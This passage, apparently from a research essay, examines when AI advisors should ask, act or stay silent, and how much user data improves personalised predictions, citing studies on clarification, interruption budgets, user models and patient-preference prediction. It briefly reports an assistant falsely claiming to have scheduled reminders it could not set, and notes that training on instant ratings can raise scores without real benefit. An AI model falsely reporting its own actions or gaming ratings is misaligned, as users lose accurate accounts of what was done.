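Silence is worth 0 in every row, so it is the best choice only when questions are burdensome, mistakes can't be undone and the advisor is unsure. It compares better with asking in a case like LookOut's, where a "no" leaves the program with nothing to do. If a "no" from Flora meant only that she would order for herself, asking would be worth 10*p* − 3. The advisor should then stay silent when *p* is below 0.3, ask between 0.3 and 0.85, and order above 0.85. Horvitz's diagram for LookOut has these three ranges.

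Flora's answer may also be wrong. With the reliability of 3 assumed earlier, it matches her preference about 95% of the time, which reduces the value of asking from 7 to 5.5. The advisor should still ask at 0.76, but the lower value means it should act from about 0.85 upwards.

The two mistakes need not be equally bad. If Flora would be upset to get beef but only a little disappointed to get quinoa, the harms might be 20 and 5. If the harm of asking her is 3, the advisor should order the quinoa once it is 80% sure that she wants it, but should order the beef only at 90%. A single confidence threshold would ignore this difference, which is likely to matter more for moral preferences than for most others.

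The thresholds can change from minute to minute with the user's circumstances. Horvitz notes that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, which raises the threshold for acting. A user in a hurry loses more when the program fails to help, which lowers the threshold. Suppose Flora will order beef out of habit unless the advisor steps in, and will lose 5 points if she wanted the meatless meal. The threshold for acting rather than staying silent then falls from 0.67 to 0.57.

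LookOut came with default values for these utilities. Users could change them or simply set the two thresholds for asking and acting. Setting a threshold is easier, but it still implies a judgement about harm. If a user lets a program act, rather than wait, only when it is at least 95% confident that the action is wanted, the user is treating an unwanted action as 19 times as bad as a wanted one is good, perhaps without realising it.

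A program can also do part of the job. When LookOut couldn't identify the date of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the right week and left the rest to the user. Horvitz's principle was that when a program is uncertain, it should do less but do it correctly. An advisor at the restaurant could point out two dishes and let Flora pick one, which would be harder to get wrong than ordering for her.

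### Working out what a question is worth

Two dishes and a yes-or-no question make the arithmetic easy. Most requests to an assistant could mean any number of things, and nobody can list every possible meaning in advance. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, deal with this in a system called REVOIR, which has language models estimate each part of the calculation:

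1. A language model writes down several guesses about what the user wants, each in ordinary words. It scores every guess from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation so far, and REVOIR turns the scores into weights that add up to 1.
2. The model drafts some candidate questions. For each one, it simulates the answer that a user would give if each guess were true.
3. After each simulated answer, REVOIR updates its guesses and estimates how well it could then act. It averages these estimates using the weights, and subtracts the cost to the user of reading the question and writing the answer.
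4. If the best question comes out ahead of acting at once, REVOIR asks it. Otherwise it acts.

The weights serve the same purpose as the 0.76, but they are a language model's verbal ratings of how well a sentence fits a conversation. The researchers chose these ratings over the model's word probabilities, which shift with irrelevant features such as typos and text length. A threshold of 0.9 protects Flora only if guesses with a weight of 0.9 are right about nine times in ten, and verbal ratings don't guarantee that.

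Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR in a simulated household, where an assistant does cooking tasks such as making an omelette for a user with hidden preferences, for instance for non-dairy milk or drinks served first. The score is the share of those preferences that the finished meal satisfies. REVOIR scored 59% for users described in its prompt and 56% for users who were not. A policy that other researchers had fine-tuned to ask questions for this task scored 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions. Even an assistant that always asked scored about six points lower than REVOIR.

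Without the descriptions, REVOIR's score fell to between 49% and 52%, so they accounted for roughly half of its lead over the fine-tuned policy. It still scored about the same as always asking, with only one eleventh of the questions. Most of the questions asked under constant asking were therefore unnecessary, but the test offers little guidance on how to weigh a user's time, because the researchers set the penalty for each question at 0.0005 on a scale where a perfect meal scored 1. They also had REVOIR ask all its questions before it started to cook, and the user could not correct it afterwards.

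A second test used ambiguous factual questions, such as who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, which has several versions. The researchers ran the same system with information gain and with value of information, which rates questions by their effect on the answer. On a small Llama model with the most generous allowance for long messages, the system asked nine questions per conversation with information gain and scored 0.54 for correctness. With value of information, it asked 5.6 and scored 0.55. A model that answered immediately scored 0.49, and one that already had the right answer and reworded it scored 0.62. Value of information therefore saved the user several questions but hardly improved the answers.

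Ordinary reasoning models did not learn to do this by thinking for longer. At higher reasoning effort, GPT-5.4-mini asked fewer questions, apparently because it spent the extra effort on composing an answer. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite often scored best when it asked nothing, because it listed the actor from every version of the film and the scoring did not penalise long answers. An advisor could also cover several possibilities when it only has to recommend, but not when it has to place one order. For example, it could tell Flora, "Have the quinoa if the animals matter most today, and the beef if you'd rather have a treat," without needing a reply.

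REVOIR looks only one question ahead, evaluating each question as if it will act as soon as it has the answer, so it can miss questions that are useful only in combination. Learning only that Flora doesn't mind eating fish, or only that she loves salmon, may not change her lunch, but learning both might. Boutilier's mathematical model of elicitation can account for such sequences because it plans over all the questions still to come. But the number of possible conversations grows so quickly that Nguyen-Hien and colleagues call exact planning intractable.

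### Relying on corrections

The case for acting first and fixing mistakes later depends on Flora noticing a wrong dish and sending it back, but she might eat it to avoid a fuss. That outcome has a value of −20, so the expected value of ordering at once falls to 2.8 + 6.24*c*, where *c* is the chance that she speaks up about a wrong dish. If asking a question subtracts 3 from the value, ordering first is better than asking only if she would correct more than about 67% of wrong orders.

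REVOIR accounts for corrections by adding the expected gain from them to the value of acting. It estimates the probability of a correction as 1 minus the weight of its best guess, so if that weight is 0.76, the probability is 24%. This amounts to assuming that every dissatisfied user complains.

In the test on ambiguous questions, REVOIR with a fairly generous word allowance needed fewer interventions from simulated users when they could correct its first answer. It asked 5.2 questions per conversation when that answer was final. When users could correct it, REVOIR asked 2.4 questions and received 1.2 corrections, for a total of 3.6 interventions. A simpler method, which kept asking until its uncertainty fell below a set level, went from 3.9 interventions to 11.9. With the smallest allowance, REVOIR's questions fell from about two to one, but corrections brought its total slightly above what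 it had been.

The researchers also checked whether people would be satisfied by the same answers as the simulated user. Members of their university, who were told what the user had meant, read finished conversations and agreed with the simulated user in 72 of 89 cases. However, they would have rejected only 8 of the 18 answers that the simulated user rejected. In six cases, the answer looked satisfactory but conflicted with the meaning the user was supposed to have in mind. A real user who accepts such an answer never sends the correction the advisor relies on.

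An advisor should therefore act before asking only when the user would notice a mistake and could easily reverse it. Flora would easily notice beef in place of quinoa. But factory-farmed chicken looks much the same on the plate as free-range chicken, so she could eat it without ever learning that the advisor had guessed wrong.

### Limiting the number of questions

A designer can instead give the advisor a fixed number of questions and let it decide how to use them. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues call this an interruption budget in *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026). They tested it on eight language models in customer service for retail, airlines, telecoms and online shopping. The simulated customers opened with a vague request and gave details only when asked. Exchanges required by company rules, such as identity checks, did not count against the budget.

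The researchers also wanted to measure how much the questions burdened the user, since one pointless question can be more annoying than two good ones. They had a language model rate each question *q* for readability, *r*, from 0 to 20, and for value, *v*, from 0 to 10. A question has high value if its answer is missing from the conversation, is unavailable through the assistant's tools, matters for the task and is something the user can supply. The cost of a conversation is then

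*A* = Σ [1 + (1 − *r*(*q*)/20) + (1 − *v*(*q*)/10)],

summed over the questions asked. Each question costs between 1 and 3 units. Suppose the advisor asks Flora whether she would give up the beef for the quinoa, and the question rates 18 for readability and 9 for value. It costs 1.2 units. If the advisor asks whether the restaurant serves beef, which it could read on the menu, the question might be just as readable but rate 1 for value, and it would cost 2.

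To test the formula against people's sense of effort, two professional annotators compared pairs of conversations without seeing their effort scores. In the 60 pairs where both conversations had the same number of questions, the annotators found the one with the higher score more tiring 75% of the time, leaving out ties. The value rating alone matched their judgments almost as often (74%), while the length of the questions did little better than chance (57%). When one conversation had more questions than the other, the annotators found it more tiring only 63% of the time, so the number of questions is a poor guide to how tiring a conversation is. But the check was small, and the two annotators only read transcripts, without having to interrupt their own work to answer questions.

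With no limit on questions, the models asked an average of 2.8 per session and scored 49.4 out of 100 on the tasks. Limits of one, two and three questions reduced the demand on users' attention by 73%, 52% and 36%, and the models kept between 86% and 94% of their score. However, they could have earned much of that score without asking anything. Questions added roughly 14 points, of which the models kept 49% with a limit of one question, 71% with two and 80% with three.

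Whether a cap is worthwhile depends on how much the user values her attention. Questions beyond the third added an average of 1.8 points per unit of cost, so a user who would give up more than about two points to avoid a unit of cost should prefer the cap. Telling the models to ask sparingly reduced the cost by only 16%, so a designer who wants fewer questions probably has to enforce the limit.

The best limit on questions also differs between models, and a model that asks a lot may need the lowest limit. In telecoms, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions per session and gained 5.5 points from them, while GPT-6-Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. When the researchers subtracted three points for each unit of attention, the three models that asked most efficiently did best with two or three questions, and the other five did best with one.

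Zhang and colleagues also compared a value-of-information rule with a plain cap, using the same budgets on three GPT models. The rule chose questions that were rated 8.8 points lower for value on a 100-point scale, and it earned 4.6 fewer points on the tasks when both used the same amount of budget. It measured something different from REVOIR's rule, which may explain why the results seem to conflict. It scored a question by how much the answer was expected to raise the probability of the most likely interpretation, without estimating how much this would improve the result. That is closer to information gain, and it has the same weakness of favouring questions whose answers change nothing. In an earlier run, the rule's estimates had no correlation with the ratings for value. A rule of this kind can't be better than the model's estimates, and when those are poor, a simple cap may serve the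 user better.

### Asking questions that fill the right gap

An advisor with a question budget can still waste questions, commonly by asking for something the user has already said. Zhang and colleagues added a step in which the model checked each proposed question against a record containing the user's earlier replies word for word, a summary of the task and links to the evidence for each entry. The model could then approve the question, replace it with a better one or drop it. At the same budget, this reduced the demand on the user's attention by a further 13% with little loss of reward. It removed 20% of the questions rated least valuable and only 5% of those rated most valuable.

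When the model reviewed its questions without the record, it dropped good and bad ones alike, and its score fell slightly for the same effort. During the memory check in the shopping tasks, the model sometimes mistook an option on a product page for something the customer had asked for. At the restaurant, this would be like deciding that Flora wants salmon because salmon is on the menu. Requiring the model to give a grounded reason before it dropped a question largely fixed this problem.

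Even with no limit on questions, the shopping assistants found only 31% of the requirements customers were holding back. So the models asked too many questions in some places and missed important ones in others. Rating the questions an assistant asks can't show which others it should have asked.

*Vision* proposes that an advisor decide whether to ask, and what to ask, based on why it is unsure. The paper's example is a home assistant deciding whether to close the blinds. If it is relying on what most people do, it should ask whether the user usually wants the blinds closed when the afternoon sun reaches her desk. If it knows her habits but can't interpret the present situation, it should ask whether she is working on the screen. If a sensor is temporarily unreliable, the assistant should wait for another reading instead of asking. Users could also limit the number of questions, postpone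 them or rule them out on certain occasions.

The same 0.76 could call for different behaviour. If it came from other diners, the advisor should ask Flora whether she generally prefers to avoid meat. If it came from her own lunches, but she had never eaten at this restaurant, the advisor might learn more by asking about the occasion. If she had ordered the meatless meal at 76 of her last 100 lunches for no reason the advisor could detect, another general question would be pointless. *Vision* suggests that the advisor might then alternate between acceptable options, or choose whichever is easiest to reverse, and ask only when a lot is at stake. Asking "Which do you feel like?" could still be worthwhile, because the answer would settle today's lunch even if the advisor learned nothing about the next one. *Vision* offers these as design proposals and reports no experiment.

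The other way to get better questions is to train the model to ask them. Pranav M R, Cherep, Maes and colleagues (2026) did this for image generation in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*. They split detailed descriptions of photographs into separate facts and hid up to 15 facts from each. A language model then rewrote the rest as a short request like one a person might make. The assistant, a model with 8 billion parameters, could question a simulated user who knew the full description. Its reward was the share of hidden facts it included in its own final description.

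Training raised that share from 28% to 78% when the simulated user answered every question and the trained and untrained versions asked the same number. When the assistant had to write its description without asking anything, the share was 15% before training and 14% after, so training had made it better at asking but not at guessing.

The trained assistants were still not good at judging when to stop asking questions. When they could decide for themselves, they stopped too soon and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less than when they had to ask one question for every hidden fact. Assistants trained with simulated users who lost patience did slightly worse with impatient users than those trained with patient ones.

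### What an interruption costs a person

The same researchers then tested the trained assistant on real people, so this is the best evidence here on how much effort users spend answering questions. In a preregistered study, 76 participants each completed six rounds, half with the trained assistant and half with the untrained one. In each round, they tried to reproduce a picture that stayed on the screen by writing a request and then answering as many questions as they liked, up to 15.

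With the trained assistant, participants answered 2.8 questions per round instead of 4.9 and finished in about seven minutes and twenty seconds instead of almost nine minutes. Their pictures were also slightly closer to the target. But each question was about 21 words longer and each answer about 17 words longer, so participants read and wrote more overall, with 267 words of dialogue per round compared with 195 for the untrained assistant. The study didn't measure how tiring they found it. The annotators in the budget study paid little attention to length, which suggests that a few long, useful questions may feel easier than many short, useless ones, but no one has checked this with the people answering them.

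The participants also behaved unlike the simulated users, who ran out of patience at random, however well the conversation was going. Pranav M R and colleagues suspect that real people keep going until they feel they have covered what is important. If so, a user's patience depends partly on the quality of the questions, and a fixed penalty of 3 per question is too simple. A good first question might make Flora more willing to answer a second.

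The timing of an offer also matters. Horvitz measured how long several LookOut users spent on a message before opening the calendar. They spent longer on longer messages, up to a length at which the time levelled off, and LookOut delayed its offers to match. It could also adjust the delay to a particular user by recording their habits. LookOut eventually withdrew a question the user ignored, but it waited longer if it calculated that the user probably wanted help or if its microphone picked up a "hmm". Later systems have tried to learn good moments to offer help from what is happening on the user's screen.

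An advisor's questions may stress users as well as take up their time. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2008 paper by Mark, Gudith and Klocke whose title gives its main finding, *The Cost of Interrupted Work: More Speed and Stress*. If people work faster but feel more stressed after an interruption, measuring only how quickly they finish would make an advisor's questions look harmless.

REVOIR and the interruption budgets leave most of this untested, because both studies used language models as users. A simulated user doesn't lose track of a conversation with friends when interrupted, or get tired of the advisor after a few days and switch it off. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tested REVOIR with a less cooperative simulated user, who brushed off a fifth of the questions with replies such as "Just go with your best guess", and it still performed well. But that user still had a fixed intention,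 which Flora may not have.

The results can also depend on how much the simulated user volunteers. In part of the budget study, adding the memory check and a budget of one question raised GPT-6-Astra's score by 11.7 points when customers revealed only what it asked about, but lowered it by 2.5 points under the benchmarks' original instructions to customers. The researchers point out that nobody knows which kind of customer is more realistic. Real people probably vary, and the same person may talk freely about flights but be guarded about her views on meat.

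Neither study asked people about their values in front of others. If the advisor asks Flora at the table how much she cares about cattle, just after her friends have been arguing about it, the burden of the question may be well above 3, and she may give the answer her friends would like to hear. Asking her on the way to the restaurant would bother her less, and she would probably answer more honestly, but the advisor wouldn't yet know whether the menu made the question necessary.

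## How much more accurate does an advisor become when it knows more?

An advisor that already knew Flora well would have less reason to question her in front of her friends. Whether knowing more makes it more accurate depends on its task. It may have to predict what she will order, find a dish that satisfies a preference she has stated (such as "no factory-farmed chicken"), or offer help when she wants it and otherwise keep quiet. An advisor can do well at one of these and badly at another. If Flora gives in and orders beef every Friday, "beef" is an accurate prediction for Friday but a poor recommendation, and she may not want the advisor to raise the subject at all.

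Her opinion of the advice can also change after the meal. *Toward Personal Intelligence Through Cooperative Observation* (Talebirad, Redman and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the rating a user gives on the spot from her later judgement of whether the advice did her good. An advisor normally learns only the rating. If designers train it to earn high ratings, the ratings can rise without the advice doing users any more good.

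### The limit set by inconsistent answers

People sometimes contradict themselves, and this limits how well anyone can predict them. Suppose Flora answers a long list of yes-or-no questions about food, answers them again two weeks later, and agrees with herself 85% of the time. Suppose also that she has a settled view on each question, that every answer has the same probability *e* of misstating it, and that her errors are independent. Two answers agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

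(1 − *e*)² + *e*² = 0.85.

This simplifies to 2*e*² − 2*e* + 0.15 = 0, and the solution below one half is *e* = (1 − √0.7)/2, or about 0.08. An advisor that knew all of her settled views would correctly predict about 92% of her answers. Watching her for longer wouldn't help, because the remaining errors are random.

The 92% limit assumes that Flora's errors are spread evenly across the questions. If she instead always gave the same answer to 70% of the questions and in effect tossed a coin on the other 30%, she would still agree with herself 85% of the time, but the best possible advisor would be right only 85% of the time. Other ways of spreading independent errors give a limit between 85% and 92%. If the errors aren't independent, perhaps because she misreads a question the same way both times, the advisor could learn to predict the misreading, which would raise its score without making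 it any better at telling what she wants.

### The limit set by what the advisor has observed

However capable an advisor is, it can only tailor its advice using what it has learned about the user. Talebirad and colleagues express this with three variables. *S* is the user's true state, including her goals, commitments and circumstances. *H* is the history, meaning everything the advisor has observed about her, including her requests. *A* is the action it takes. The bound is

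I(*S*; *A*) ≤ I(*S*; *H*).

The mutual information between two variables, I(*X*; *Y*), is the expected information gain about one from learning the other. The advisor's actions can't contain more information about the user's state than its history does, because the advisor works out its actions from that history, and processing information can lose some of it but can't add any. General knowledge about people or food can improve the advice, but it doesn't reveal anything more about this user.

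Suppose the advisor thinks it equally likely that Flora puts animals first or taste first, so its uncertainty is 1 bit. It then sees one lunch, which matches her preference with probability 0.73. This reduces the uncertainty by only 0.16 bits on average, so a recommendation based on that lunch alone can carry at most 0.16 bits about her preference, however powerful the model. A direct answer that is right 95% of the time would raise the limit to 0.71 bits.

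A higher limit doesn't guarantee better advice. An advisor that always recommended the dish Flora liked less would have the same mutual information with her preference as one that always recommended the dish she liked more. New observations may also be irrelevant to which dish she prefers, such as a calendar entry showing that she is having lunch at one o'clock. Or the advisor may fail to use the information it has.

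Researchers can therefore improve an advisor by giving it more to observe or by making it better at using what it has observed. To find out how much the observations matter for a particular system, they have to keep the model fixed and vary the data. Talebirad and colleagues propose testing a model with no personal data, with a fixed profile, with the user's recent notes, with traces such as calendar entries, and with all three kinds of data together. They would also add irrelevant text of similar length, to check that a longer prompt doesn't explain the result. They have not yet run the experiment. Their prototype had a single user, one of the researchers, and they acknowledge that six months of that person's records can't show what caused any improvement.

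### What a computer screen reveals about its user

Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues (2025), in *Creating General User Models from Computer Use*, describe a General User Model that takes in emails, screenshots or anything else a language model can read, and turns them into plain statements about the user, each with a confidence score. If a wedding invitation is on the screen, the system might infer with full confidence that the user is invited, and with a confidence of 0.4 that he needs to buy or rent a suit. For each new statement, the system looks up related older ones, and the language model rewrites them and revises their scores. In one example, the system had recorded that the user sometimes looked at ice cream recipes while writing. After he sent some to a colleague during a meeting, it revised the statement to say that ice cream recipes regularly distracted him, and raised its confidence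 from 6 to 10 out of 10.

Eighteen people let the system read their last 200 emails, then judged a sample of its statements and found 76% correct. A version that couldn't look up older statements scored 73%, and one that could neither look up nor revise them scored 74%, so combining evidence over time did not make the statements detectably more accurate. In direct comparisons, however, participants preferred the full system's statements 62% of the time, compared with 46% and 42% for the other two versions.

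The full system was also better at judging when it might be wrong. This was measured by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and whether the statement was correct (1 or 0), so lower is better. Looking up older statements reduced the score from 0.36 to 0.17, and every statement with the maximum confidence was correct. But 0.17 is only slightly better than the score of about 0.18 that a system would have got by giving every statement a confidence of 76%.

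The Brier score was worse when five people let the system watch their screens for five days. They judged 79% of its statements correct, but it scored 0.28, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by giving every statement 50% confidence. Shaikh and colleagues explain that the system was mostly underconfident, which they consider safer than being overconfident. That is probably true for an advisor that places orders, but underconfidence would also make the advisor ask Flora questions it could already answer.

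A statement can be correct but useless, as "The user is at a computer" would be. More data can also introduce more errors. The system read a phishing email sent to one participant and inferred with fairly high confidence that the participant was interested in the email's subject. The five people who shared their screens also received suggestions from an assistant built on the model, and they rated a quarter of these 6 or 7 out of 7. Another fifth were on the right track, but the assistant failed to carry them out. For example, it told one participant that it had scheduled reminders, which it had no way to do, and knowing more about him would not have fixed that.

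### Learning when help is wanted

Shao, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Personalization*, used the General User Model in Coco, a desktop assistant that learns when to offer help. A fairly small model, which can run on the user's own machine, looks at recent screenshots and stored context. It writes down what the user has been doing, what she probably wants, and whether to offer help and why. If it decides to offer help, a second agent prepares it.

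Coco counts an offer as right if the user engages with it and wrong if she rejects it. It might learn from this alone to stay silent, since the user can't reject an offer that was never made. So the model also searches the record for times when the user got stuck, repeated an operation or asked an AI for help, and treats its earlier silence as a mistake. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that these are only possible missed opportunities. Coco then uses all this feedback either to retrain the model or to rewrite a list of rules in its instructions.

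To test Coco without recording real people, the researchers took existing recordings of long computer tasks and had a language model decide when four invented users would want help. They scored Coco by F1, which combines precision (the share of its offers that the user wants) with recall (the share of wanted help that it offers):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Rewriting the rules raised F1 from 0.186 to 0.483 on a model with 9 billion parameters. Across three models, the best version of Coco scored between 0.35 and 0.48, compared with 0.12 to 0.19 before adaptation. An unadapted 9-billion-parameter model scored only 0.393 when given the description used to invent the user, so learning from feedback helped more here than an accurate profile.

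Removing the stored context while keeping the feedback comes close to the experiment that Talebirad and colleagues propose. On the 9-billion-parameter model, this reduced F1 from 0.483 to 0.388. That is still about twice the score before adaptation, so most of the improvement did not depend on a long memory of the user. On the other two models, the same change to the same method reduced F1 by only 0.035 and 0.017. How much an advisor gains from knowing more seems to depend a good deal on the model.

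The averages also hide large differences between the invented users. These are the F1 scores on the 9-billion-parameter model:

| Invented user | Before adaptation | With the user's true description | After adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation first | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.52 |
| Eager, hands-on | 0.14 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Learning-oriented | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| Reserved | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.21 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from the first two users. There was none for the learning-oriented user, who wanted help only when stuck. The other two models showed much the same pattern. Before adaptation, the models rarely offered help, so they had the most room to improve with users who wanted a lot of it.

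The adapted model also interrupted more often when it shouldn't have. Its false-alarm rate rose from 0.047 to 0.249, which Shao and colleagues call a slight increase. If a user wants help at 40 moments out of 100, then at the average rates adaptation would bring her about 13 more welcome offers and about 12 more unwelcome ones. She would be better off only if an unwelcome offer did no more harm than a welcome one did good. If it did twice as much harm, like a wrong lunch order in the earlier example, she would be better off with the unadapted model. F1 doesn't capture this difference because it counts an unwanted offer and a missed opportunity as equally bad.

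Ten people then used Coco on their own computers for a week, and its average score rose from 0.199 to 0.515. On the first day, Coco scored zero with six of them because it made no suggestion they found helpful, but all six later received some they found helpful. One of the researchers tried Coco separately, and its rules for that person became more precise over a week. By the second day, it had learned that a visible "TODO" often meant the researcher would welcome help. By the fifth, it offered help when the researcher was filling in a "TODO", but not when they were scrolling through the document to check it.

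This is encouraging, but the score in the user study was a proxy for F1. The study counted a thumbs-up as a wanted offer, a thumbs-down or dismissal as an unwanted one, and a request for help while Coco was silent as a missed opportunity. It probably missed some of Coco's failures, because it didn't count times when a participant wanted help but didn't ask for it. The score can also improve without any change in Coco. If a participant approves five offers, rejects five and makes ten requests, the score is 0.40. If she later approves and rejects the same number but makes no requests because the novelty has worn off, the score rises to 0.67. Shao and colleagues don't describe a control group using a version of Coco that didn't learn, so we can't tell how much of the rise came from adaptation.

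### What people say about themselves

An advisor could interview a person for two hours instead of watching her for a week. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI voice interviewer question 1,052 US adults about their lives and opinions. The participants also filled in surveys, played games for real money, and repeated everything except the interview two weeks later. The interviews took place in 2024, but the figures here come from a 2026 revision of the paper. In that version, Claude Opus 5.5 played each participant using different kinds of data. For the survey questions, the researchers withheld the answers that the model had to predict.

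| What the model knew | Survey answers predicted | Correlation with personality scores | Average error in the games, from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic details | 60.4% | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| A paragraph by the participant | 59.7% | 0.75 | 0.27 |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| The interview | 69.4% | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.86 | 0.29 |
| The participant's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 0.95 | 0.21 |

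Always choosing the most common survey answer would have been right 59.3% of the time, so demographic details added only about one percentage point. The interview and the other survey answers together added more than 13 points, about two thirds of the gap to the rate at which participants repeated their own answers. That rate is a useful benchmark, but a better predictor could in principle exceed it, because people make new errors when they answer a second time.

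Richer data also made the simulations more individual. Peng and colleagues had reported in 2026 that "digital twins", which are simulations of particular people, distort those people in systematic ways. Park and colleagues repeated some of their tests. A twin built from demographic details agreed with the real person 61% of the time and with a generic simulation, given no personal information, 75% of the time. A twin built from the interview and surveys agreed with the person 73% of the time and with the generic simulation 64% of the time. A twin built from the participant's own paragraph still leaned towards the stereotype for that person's age, sex, race and politics.

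Accuracy also improved with better use of the same data. An open model given the interview and survey answers predicted 69.0% of the answers correctly, and training it on other participants' responses raised this to 75.2%. A model with the same training but only demographic details reached 62.2%. Training on other people's responses therefore couldn't replace information about the person, as the information bound would lead us to expect.

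In the games, participants decided, for example, how much money to give to a stranger or contribute to a common pool. The richest simulations had an average error of 0.29, slightly worse than the 0.28 from predicting the group's average for everyone. They also tracked differences between people less closely than the simulations built from demographic details did. The model tended toward the choices that would earn the most money, and knowing more about the person didn't correct this. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express but not how they act on them when money or reputation is at stake.

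This is bad news for an advisor like Flora's, because choosing between beef and quinoa is more like dividing money than answering a survey. She has to give up something she would enjoy for the sake of others. After two hours of conversation, the advisor might be able to predict what she would say about animal welfare but not what she would choose for lunch. There were only five games, though, and none involved food.

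Three of the researchers later co-founded a company that develops simulations of people, after they had collected the data and done the first analyses.

### Patients who can no longer answer

Doctors sometimes have to treat patients who can't say what they want. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024) begins with a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state who left no instructions. Her husband and parents disagree about whether she would have wanted to be kept alive. In such cases relatives usually have to make the choice the patient would have made, and their accuracy is a baseline for any AI system that might help them.

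People close to a patient predict the patient's treatment choices less accurately than most would probably expect. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) drew on 16 studies in which people said what treatment they would want in imaginary situations and someone close to them, usually a relative, tried to predict their answers. Across 2,595 pairs, the predictions were right about 68% of the time. People the patient had chosen for the task did no better than those assigned by law.

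Shalowitz and colleagues compared these predictions with a simple rule based on US opinion surveys. The rule assumes that a patient wants life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance of regaining the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and otherwise does not. It was right in 78.5% of cases, and the people close to the patients were right in 78.4% of the same cases, which the researchers think were easier than average. So a rule that used no information about the individual did as well as people who may have known the patient for decades. But in one survey, 75% of adults said they would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery, and the rule would be wrong about everyone else.

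*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) claims that relatives are no more reliable than chance. This doesn't fit the 68% figure, since random guesses on yes-or-no questions would be right half the time. But the paper also cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their preferences unpredictably, and no relative or computer could foresee such changes.

The evidence is mixed on whether discussing treatment beforehand makes predictions of a patient's preferences more accurate. Shalowitz and colleagues report that it did not. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, which found a median agreement of 71% in a set of related studies, includes two studies in which predictions were more accurate after a discussion. In a 1994 study of 50 pairs, accuracy was 29% higher on average when the pair had discussed the patient's preferences. Pairs who have these conversations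 may differ from others in many ways, so the discussion may not have caused the difference. In the other study, from 1997, relatives predicted better if they had listened to the patient discussing values with a researcher.

Several researchers have proposed using computers to predict patients' wishes more accurately. Funer and Hempeler's *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (2026) traces the proposals from statistical models based on facts such as age, education and religion to an "autonomy algorithm" that would search health records and social media. Earp and colleagues, in the 2024 paper that opens with the young woman, suggested training a language model on a patient's own emails, posts and medical records. Studies of whether this is feasible have only recently begun, and according to *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, research has yet to show whether AI predicts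 patients' wishes better or worse than relatives do.

A language model that can imitate someone's emails may still predict her medical choices poorly. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (2026) argues that personal writing makes the prediction more accurate when it contains information that bears directly on the decision, such as remarks about treatment, risk or religion. The interview study supports a weaker version of this claim, in which indirect evidence can also help. The interviews directly answered only about one in ten of the survey questions, but they gave the model grounds for inferring the answers to another four in ten. For example, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. Indirect evidence still needs some connection to the decision, and a thousand emails about meetings may contain nothing relevant to life support.

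Funer and Hempeler would rather developers helped people record their wishes while they still can. This is partly for accuracy, since an instruction that the patient thought about and wrote down is direct evidence of what she wanted, while a prediction is inferred from other information. But such instructions are often too vague for the case at hand, and many people never write any, so predictions would still be useful.

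### Where more data stops helping

When Park and colleagues removed a random 80% of each two-hour interview transcript, their simulation still predicted 67.1% of the survey answers, compared with 69.4% using the whole interview. The equivalent of 24 minutes of interview thus provided about three quarters of the improvement over demographic details. The other 96 minutes added 2.3 percentage points, while combining the full interview with survey answers added 3.4. The survey answers were better for predicting attitudes, and the interview was better for predicting work and family background, religion and well-being. After half an hour of conversation, an advisor may learn more about its user from a different kind of evidence than from talking longer.

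A record can also be too long for a model to use well. Shao and colleagues compared giving language models a complete record of past conversations with giving them a memory that picks out relevant parts. When the record was short enough for the model to read at once, GPT-5.5 answered 94% of questions correctly with the complete record and 82% with the selected parts. On a set with much longer records, it answered 51% correctly with the complete record and 68% with the selected parts. The complete record contains at least as much information as the selected parts, so the model must have failed to use some of it.

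More accuracy is useful only if it changes what the advisor does. With the values used earlier, the advisor should order Flora's lunch without asking only when it is at least 90% sure which dish she wants. If it could predict her lunch as well as the best of the Claude simulations predicted survey answers, it would be 73% sure. Even 80%, roughly how often participants repeated their own answers, would not be enough. So on an average day the advisor should still ask Flora, even if it has her answers from a two-hour interview and a long survey.

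## What does monitoring cost the person who is watched?

An advisor that watches Flora could ask her fewer questions, but everything it watches reveals something about her, and often about the people around her. How bad this is for her depends on what the advisor watches, who can access the record, and what the advisor does with it.

### What each source saves and exposes

Talebirad and colleagues order the possible sources of information about a user from deliberate reports to brain signals. In a deliberate report, Flora tells the advisor what she ate and what she thinks about it. This reveals the least about her because she controls what goes in, but it saves her no work, and people tend to let their reports lapse. The researcher who used the group's prototype for six months wrote 24 daily logs in January, 9 in February and 12 in March, and logged nearly every day only in May and June.

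If Flora connected her calendar, messages or screen, she could skip most of this writing. The advisor could see that she is meeting friends at one o'clock and that she looked up the menu last night. It could also compare her behavior with her intentions, and notice that she keeps ordering beef despite repeatedly resolving to eat less meat. But these sources reveal more than she would choose to report. An advisor searching her email for restaurant bookings also has access to her bank statements and her doctor's letters.

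Smart glasses or a wearable microphone would capture things that never appear on a screen. The advisor could hear her friends' arguments about factory farming, so she wouldn't have to summarise them. It would also record her friends, the waiter and the people at the next table.

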